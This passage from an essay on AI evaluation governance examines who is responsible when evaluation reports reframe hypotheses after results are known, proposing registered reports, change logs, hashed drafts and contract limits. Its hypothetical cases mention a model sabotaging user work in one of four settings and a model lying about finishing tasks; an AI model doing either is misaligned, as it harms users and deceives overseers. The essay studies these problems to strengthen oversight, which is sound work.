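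American law goes much further for financial audits. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used it to extend Rule 13b2-2. A company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, may not coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the company's auditor if they knew or should have known that this could make its financial statements materially misleading. The text in SEC's *Regulation 13b-2* gives four examples of what they may not push an auditor to do:

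- issue a report that the circumstances do not justify
- skip procedures that professional standards require
- leave a report in place when it should be withdrawn
- keep matters from the company's audit committee

The SEC meant these words broadly. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (SEC, 2003), which adopted the rule, lists conduct that could break it, such as offering the auditor future work, threatening to cancel a contract because the auditor objects to the accounts, or supplying a misleading legal analysis. An attempt counts even if the auditor resists. The rule can also apply before the audit begins, for example if a company offers to hire an audit firm only if the firm approves the accounts.

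Congress had referred to influence "for the purpose of" making the statements misleading, but the SEC chose the lower standard of "knew or should have known". The SEC gave the example of an officer who stops an auditor from doing a check because he wants to hide his own embezzlement. He isn't trying to mislead investors, but he should know that the accounts could end up wrong. Shaffer (2017) argues in *A Compromise* that the rule should require actual knowledge of the misrepresentation, though not an intent to deceive.

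Holding the requester responsible as well as the signer has the advantage of discouraging improper requests. If only the signer is responsible, a developer with power over an evaluator can keep making such requests and lose nothing when the evaluator refuses.

Rule 13b2-2 does not cover AI evaluations, and it is an imperfect model for a rule that would. A company writes its own financial statements and the auditor reports on them, so the misleading document is the company's. The nearest equivalent would be a developer pressing an external reviewer to endorse its own misleading risk report. An AI rule would need different wording to protect an evaluator's report.

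Deciding who is responsible for a revised report's framing would also require separating pressure from correction. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on an assessment's results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on conclusions. Changes to a reported hypothesis are hard to classify this way. Replacing "we predicted" with "we explored" looks like a small factual correction, but it can change what readers conclude.

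Some commenters on the SEC's proposal feared that it would make companies and others less willing to talk to auditors. The SEC answered that existing law already prohibited most of the conduct, and that it did not intend to punish honest, reasonable mistakes or active debate about accounting. An AI rule would need a similar exemption, because most of the known requests from external reviewers have improved developers' reports.

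### The case for sharing responsibility

Everyone involved could instead share responsibility, according to what they knew, how much power they had and what they stood to gain. Scientists already do this to some extent. ORBIT's *Addressing Accountability and Transparency in Scientific Authorship* describes a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that holds all authors accountable for their own contributions and calls for some of them to be accountable for the integrity of the whole. Holding reviewers accountable for their own requests would be a modest extension.

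Knowledge matters because a reviewer who doesn't know that a hypothesis was a priori can hardly be blamed for suggesting its removal, unless the reviewer should have asked. Power matters because a suggestion from someone who can cancel the project is effectively an order. Benefit seems less important, since a reviewer with nothing to gain can still mislead readers. Pleger and Sager's scheme for judging clients' influence likewise gives most weight to whether the influence violates scientific standards. Benefit is mainly a reason for the party that gains to be more careful.

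Two people can each be fully responsible for the same act, so sharing responsibility doesn't have to let everyone blame someone else. If a passenger urges a driver to speed and the driver does, the passenger is at fault, but the driver is no less responsible. In the same way, an author can owe readers a full account of a changed hypothesis while the requester answers separately for having pressed for the change. This version of the shared view is the most convincing of the three positions because it preserves the author's duty and also holds people responsible when their names aren't on the report.

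### A reviewer asks for a clearer threshold after testing

Suppose a model completes 3 of 12 practice break-ins to computer networks, and its developer writes that the model's ability is "limited". An external reviewer who has seen the score asks what result would have worried the company. The developer then adds to the report that a dangerous model would complete at least 6.

If the author is responsible, the fault is entirely the developer's, because it chose the threshold of six and knows it had not set one before testing. Holding requesters responsible would not change this, because the reviewer asked a fair question and could not block the report. The answer would be different if the developer needed the reviewer's approval to release the model and the reviewer insisted on a threshold that appeared to have been set before testing.

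On the view that responsibility is shared, the reviewer also bears a small part of it, because it knew that testing was over and could have asked the developer to write "we set this threshold after seeing the results". METR's request for falsifiable claims about Claude Opus 4.6 raised the same problem, though METR published the request.

### A developer asks for a failed prediction to become "exploratory"

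An evaluator predicts in its test plan that a developer's new safety training will halve the rate at which a model lies. The rate does not fall. After reading the draft, the developer points out that the test is new and the sample small, and asks the evaluator to put the result under the heading "exploratory". But that heading would hide the evaluator's failed prediction.

An evaluator that agrees to a developer's request for a false label is responsible as the author. If it refuses, no one has broken a rule that applies only to authors, even though the developer tried to mislead readers. A rule modelled on the SEC's would hold the developer responsible in both cases, if it used its power over publication or access and should have known that the label was false. A developer that had never seen the test plan might honestly believe the test was exploratory, and then the evaluator should correct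 the developer.

On the shared view, an evaluator that gives in is still at fault, but the developer is more at fault if it knew about the plan and hinted that the evaluator could lose future access.

If the developer is right that the test was weak, the evaluator can report that it predicted a halving, found no fall, and now thinks the test was too weak to settle the question. A developer that argued for this wording would be taking part in the kind of debate the SEC meant to protect.

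### A regulator asks for a report built around a legal category

Now suppose a law restricts models that give attackers "substantial assistance". The regulator reads the developer's report on the 12 practice break-ins and asks for a new version organised around whether the model gives such assistance. The regulator is entitled to an answer, but the developer did not design the tests to measure assistance to attackers, and readers of the new version might think it had.

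The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends defining in advance exactly what a test should measure, partly because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. Three successes in 12 attempted break-ins might be relevant to "substantial assistance", but someone still has to explain the connection.

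The developer gave that explanation, so under the author's rule the developer is responsible for it. The regulator has more power than any reviewer, but applying the law is its job. It would become responsible as a requester if it told the developer to delete the original question, since it should know that this would mislead other readers. Under the shared view, the developer also has a duty to say what the tests were for, because the regulator may not know. The developer could avoid most of the problem by leaving the original report unchanged and answering the legal question in a separate section.

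### What each party should disclose

The three positions disagree about blame, but they support much the same disclosures.

| Party | What it should tell readers |
|---|---|
| Author, whether developer or evaluator | The original claim, the new claim, what it knew about the results when it made the change, who asked for the change and why it agreed |
| External reviewer | Which changes to claims it requested, and which results it had seen by then |
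| Developer commenting on an evaluator's report | Its power over publication, access and payment, and any request to change a claim, even if the evaluator refused |
| Regulator | The text of its request, the legal reason for it, and whether it told the author to remove anything |

Current guidance covers part of this question. The International Network wants evaluators to decide what they are evaluating for before they test, and to state this in their reports. If they adjust the procedure during testing, it says they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Evaluators could record changes to a claim in the same way. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), explains that readers use an evaluation's stated purpose to judge whether its design and metrics were appropriate. If an evaluator rewrites the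 purpose afterwards, readers will judge the design against the wrong aim.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. An evaluator could disclose all five and still conceal that its hypothesis had changed.

Contracts can stop evaluators from speaking openly even when they want to. In excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 from its agreements with outside testers, "confidential information" included the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by those terms would have needed permission to tell readers how much control OpenAI had. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts, and its 2026 agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce allow more disclosure. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from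 METR, Apollo and Transluce, note that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

The duty to disclose should cover only requests to reframe a report, because people would comment less frankly if they expected every discarded suggestion to be published. An author can usually disclose such a request without revealing confidential information, for instance by writing, "After testing, we lowered the threshold on a reviewer's advice."

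### When an evaluator softens a claim unasked

An evaluator might weaken a sentence because it expects the developer to object. This is not passive HARKing, because nobody has made a request, and a rule like the SEC's would not apply unless the developer had done something to prompt the change. The evaluator is responsible for the sentence. If the evidence was weak, softening the claim may be good editing, as it may have been when METR left some unflattering claims about companies out of its Frontier Risk Report.

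The developer may still share responsibility for the conditions that made the evaluator cautious. If it dropped its last evaluator after a critical report, the next one may be cautious even without a threat. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures would help with unspoken pressure, which a ban on improper requests would miss.

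### When a developer summarises an evaluator's findings

Developers often describe outside evaluators' results in their own system cards. Suppose an evaluator set out to test whether a model would sabotage its user's work in any of four settings, and the model did so in one. The developer writes that the evaluator "found no sabotage in three realistic settings". This is true, but the developer has replaced the evaluator's question with one that has a more favorable answer.

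The developer wrote the summary and is responsible for it. COPE has considered a similar problem, in which journal editors alter reviewers' comments. Its committee members were most concerned about editors who withhold a whole review because they disagree with it. Leaving out the fourth setting is a smaller omission of the same kind, and harder for readers to notice.

The evaluator may share the responsibility if it approved the summary. ICMJE warns that thanking people in a paper can imply that they endorse its data and conclusions, so it advises editors to require their written permission. A developer could similarly get an evaluator's written approval of any passage that names it. If the evaluator never saw the passage, the developer should disclose that in the card. An evaluator that did see it should have checked that the summary kept its original question, and any evaluator that later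 notices a distortion should be free to correct it publicly.

### When a reviewer endorses text it requested

A reviewer suggests a new threat model, the developer adopts it, and the reviewer then announces that it agrees with the report. Readers will probably think that the two organisations reached the same view independently. If the reviewer would have approved its own suggestion whether or not it was right, the endorsement is no further evidence that the threat model is sound.

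Journals often ask reviewers to look at revised manuscripts, and COPE encourages reviewers to accept these requests. Those reviewers advise an editor who can see their earlier comments and weigh their approval accordingly. But an AI developer may quote a reviewer's approval to the public without the comments that led to it.

A reviewer that supplies a report's central argument has also done part of an author's work. It would not qualify as an author under ICMJE's rules unless it approved the final text and accepted responsibility for the whole, but ICMJE would want the authors to acknowledge the contribution and specify what it was. COPE similarly requires editors who review a manuscript themselves to do so openly rather than pose as an additional anonymous reviewer.

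The reviewer can still usefully report that the developer answered its objections. But it should identify the passages it suggested and exclude them from any general endorsement. A different reviewer who has seen the original draft should assess those passages.

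## How can a report keep its original hypotheses visible?

An author can reliably disclose a changed hypothesis only if somebody recorded the original. The best record is a dated plan, written before testing, that an outsider can compare with the published report. A developer that can't show outsiders its plans can still log changed claims, or publish proof that a confidential draft existed on a certain date. Contracts can also limit what a developer may ask an evaluator to change. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from psychology and medicine, and nobody has published a measurement of how well any of them prevents passive HARKing in AI evaluation.

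### Registered reports

Researchers can preregister a plan without anyone else reading it, but a journal reviews a registered report in two stages. At Stage 1, the authors submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses for review before they collect data. If a reviewer asks for a different hypothesis at this stage, the new one is still a priori because nobody has any results yet. Once the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan.

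The authors then run the study and submit the complete paper for Stage 2. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan, explained any departures and drew conclusions that the data support. They can't reject the paper because a prediction failed, so the authors have much less reason to accept a reframing request they think is wrong.

The parapsychologist Martin Johnson proposed a similar arrangement in 1975, partly to stop experimenters from changing their hypotheses to fit the outcome. Christopher Chambers introduced the modern format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013.

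*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but 44% of the registered reports.

HARKing can't explain the whole gap in positive results between registered reports and ordinary papers. Ordinary journals also turn down null results, and some authors p-hack. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of, and the first registered reports, in 2014, were replications of earlier studies. Because the format blocks several problems at once, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from reviewers' requests.

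Preregistration on its own probably does less. In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology publications and 79% of those that were not preregistered. Some of the preregistered publications were registered reports. Not every later comparison has found a difference.

A registered plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the paper. The COMPare project's count of unannounced outcomes suggests that medical journals often miss departures from registered plans. Stage 2 reviewers of a Registered Report are supposed to make that comparison, but reviewers of an ordinary preregistered study may never open the registry.

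An AI version of a registered report would need a substitute for the journal's promise to publish. An external reviewer could approve the developer's threat model, benchmarks and baselines before testing, and the developer could agree to let the reviewer publish an assessment whatever the scores. METR's early advice on gpt-oss-120b had some features of a Stage 1 review, but METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

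### A trial that reported its failed prediction

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) mostly separates its planned analyses from later ones. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

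Before the participants started, the team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that stores dated research plans. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. The team expected AI to help, and chose the sample size by assuming that 40.4% of the AI users and 18.8% of the others would succeed. Only 4 of the 77 AI users (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 others (6.6%) succeeded.

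Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI users completed the cell-growing task, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. A reviewer could easily have noticed this result. If the reviewer had persuaded the authors to make cell growing their main hypothesis, readers would have seen a successful prediction that AI helps novices. They could still have found the original hypothesis in the registration.

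| Analysis | When the team planned it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | Before the trial | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Completing each later task separately | Before learning who had used AI | No significant difference on any task, counting all participants |
| Pooled estimate across the five tasks | After the results | Success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times |

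Hong and colleagues label the pooled estimate post hoc in both the abstract and the estimate's section heading. The label matters because this estimate is the basis for one of the trial's most reassuring findings, that AI probably doesn't multiply novices' success by more than about 2.6. The planned test could not have supported that finding because, with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

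The labelling is less clear for an analysis of how far participants got through each task, which also favoured AI. It is labelled exploratory in the discussion, but the heading above omits that label and reads that AI access "accelerates progress". Someone skimming the headings could mistake that for a planned result.

The team also made two changes to its plan, and it reports both. It replaced the statistical test because there were too few successes for the original one, and after the trial it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original. It made both changes before the analysts knew which participants had used AI, so they could not tell which group a change would favour.

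An evaluation of a single AI model has no comparison group, so a developer who wants to hide from reviewers which scores are the new model's could test older models alongside it and give them all code names. The reviewers would settle any disputed threshold before anyone revealed which scores belonged to which model. This would work only if the models were close in ability, since otherwise the reviewers could guess which was the newest.

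### Thresholds shared before testing

Full registered reports may be too slow for many model releases, but a developer can still fix its thresholds in advance. METR suggested this after OpenAI declined to share its thresholds for gpt-oss-120b. Ideally, METR wrote, a developer would publish defined thresholds and not update them for each new model. Since that is difficult when developers adopt new benchmarks, METR proposed that developers instead update their concrete thresholds regularly and share them with the public or external reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

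To keep its original hypotheses visible, a developer would write down the benchmark, the expert baseline that serves as the threshold, and what it would conclude from a score above or below it. It would send this to a reviewer before testing, while there was still time to change the test. After testing, the developer would report the score next to the threshold. If it now thought the threshold was wrong, it would report both the old and new thresholds and explain the change.

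A developer that can guess the score from earlier tests could still set the threshold just above that score, so the reviewer needs to know which results the developer has already seen. Naming a threshold in advance also does not make the test severe if most dangerous models would score below it.

A developer may also override its threshold, as OpenAI's policy allows. If only the reviewer saw the threshold, readers depend on the reviewer being free to tell them about the override.

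Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing evaluations to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This makes the developer commit to a stated claim, but the developer must also say before the tests what evidence would refute it. Otherwise, the developer can decide afterwards that nothing did.

### A log of changed claims

Some claims will change in review even if the plan was good. If the reviewer publishes its reviews of both the original and the revised report, as METR did for Anthropic, readers can see which objections the reviewer dropped. METR also included an appendix on the differences between its two reviews of the section on automated research. Readers also need to know what the author originally claimed, because a list of dropped objections only describes the reviewer's opinions.

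A short log could tell them. Here is an entry for the invented model that completed 3 of 12 practice break-ins, whose developer added a threshold after a reviewer's question:

| Item | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim, 3 June | "The model's ability to break into networks is limited." |
| Revised claim, 17 June | "The model's ability is limited. We would expect a dangerous model to complete at least 6 of the 12 break-ins." |
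| Results known by 17 June | All 12. The model had completed 3. |
| Who asked | An external reviewer, on 10 June, after seeing the score |
| What the reviewer asked | "What result would have worried you?" |
| Why we agreed | The original claim gave readers no way to judge what "limited" meant. |
| Status of the threshold | Post hoc for this model. We will use it unchanged for the next one. |

The most important entries are the results known at the time and the status of the threshold. Without them, the log would show that the wording changed but not that the developer chose a threshold of six after seeing a result of three. An evaluator could use the same form for a developer's requests, and should log any request to change a claim, even one the evaluator refused.

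Logs depend on people filling them in honestly. A developer could make a request by phone, or an author could record a substantial change as a "clarification". Logs also add paperwork, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that additional forms and checklists duplicate effort and that few people have adopted them. Adding these entries to the changelogs that some developers already publish would probably be easier than creating another document. The log should also leave out ordinary edits, or readers will have trouble finding the few changes that matter.

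Readers can also check a developer's summary against a separate report by the evaluator. The biosecurity group SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Readers can then notice if the developer's summary answers a different question from the one SecureBio set out to test. SecureBio also publishes errata if it finds mistakes or changes its opinion.

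### Dated hashes of confidential drafts

A developer may have good reasons for keeping a draft secret, but it can still prove that the draft existed by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and recovering the file from the string is impractical.

Before testing, the developer would hash its draft and post the hash on a public registry that dates entries and doesn't let users alter them. If someone later asked whether the threshold had changed, the developer would show the draft to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would hash the file and check that the result matched the public hash. Readers would learn whether the threshold had changed without seeing the rest of the draft.

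Hashing drafts has several weaknesses. A developer could hash ten drafts with different thresholds and later show the auditor only the most convenient one, so it should number its hashes and let the auditor see every draft. An outsider could also work out the contents of a very short file by hashing every likely version, such as every percentage from 0 to 100, unless the developer had added a long random string to it. A hash can show that a draft existed by a certain date but not when testing began, so the auditor also needs the test records.

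No developer seems to have publicly done this with a risk report. Hong and colleagues did something related when they assigned participants to groups. They used random numbers from a public "beacon" run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which issues each number with the time attached. The team registered in advance which times it would use, so its statistician could not try several assignments and choose the preferred one.

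### Limits on what a developer can ask for

A contract can rule out some reframing requests, which a record would only make visible afterwards. If the contract gives the developer a general veto, the developer can block an evaluator's report for any reason, including the report's conclusions. If it lets the developer review the report only for secrets, the developer has to identify a passage and explain what harm publishing it would do. The developer could then ask the evaluator to remove details of how a model was trained, but not to call a failed prediction "exploratory", because that change protects no secret.

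The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers could request redactions only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Intellectual property is the broadest of the permitted reasons, and a developer could claim that it covers an old threshold. A contract could address this by always letting the evaluator say that a claim had changed and when, even if the original wording had to stay secret.

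The forum's main standard is AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025 and describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, says it applies the standard by choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. Developers see those reports before publication to identify confidential business information, but they cannot redact results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also discloses any funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results.

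In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman says he thinks the standard behind these terms is much weaker than it looks. AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. In METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR did disclose the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but the checklist question did not require METR to mention them. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

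Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. This is the more serious problem for passive HARKing, because an evaluator that wants to test the next model may agree to a reframing request that the developer had no contractual right to make. Disclosing the relationship would warn readers, but they still wouldn't know which sentence changed.

None of the AEF-1 requirements that SecureBio and Bak-Coleman describe covers changed hypotheses directly, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still present a post hoc hypothesis as its original one. The forum could fix this by adding a checklist question about whether any claim changed after the results were known and who asked for the change.

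Official rules are still developing. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts what independence and qualifications the EU should expect of external evaluators under its Code of Practice. The Commission has since published a report on the resulting workshop.

### Delay, secrecy and surprises

Careful planning takes time that evaluators may not have. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and their article came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a newer model before the eight weeks of laboratory work ended. A Stage 1 review would have added to the delay. Some journals shorten the wait by letting authors say in advance when they will submit a plan, so the editor can recruit reviewers early. A developer could also book an external reviewer while training the model, and reuse most of the previous plan.

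A hypothesis is usually less sensitive than the test, so a developer can often disclose the hypothesis while keeping the test secret. In its summary of guidance from Canada's AI safety institute, UK AISI describes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state an evaluation's intent and methods clearly but withhold dangerous details, such as datasets on biological weapons. A developer could similarly announce that it will compare its model with the median expert on a private set of virology questions without publishing the questions. If even the threshold would reveal too much, the developer could give it to a reviewer or publish a hash of it.

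Suppose testers unexpectedly find a model lying about whether it has finished its work. A rule against unplanned tests would stop them from investigating a real danger. They could instead write down a hypothesis about when the model lies, date it, and test it on tasks they have not yet used. SecureBio already keeps some of its tasks private and compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. Evaluators could similarly reserve tasks for hypotheses that arise during testing.

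A reserve costs money, and it may be too small to show anything about behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand runs. If the testers can't run a new test before publication, they can report what they saw, say that they had not expected it, and test the hypothesis in the next evaluation.
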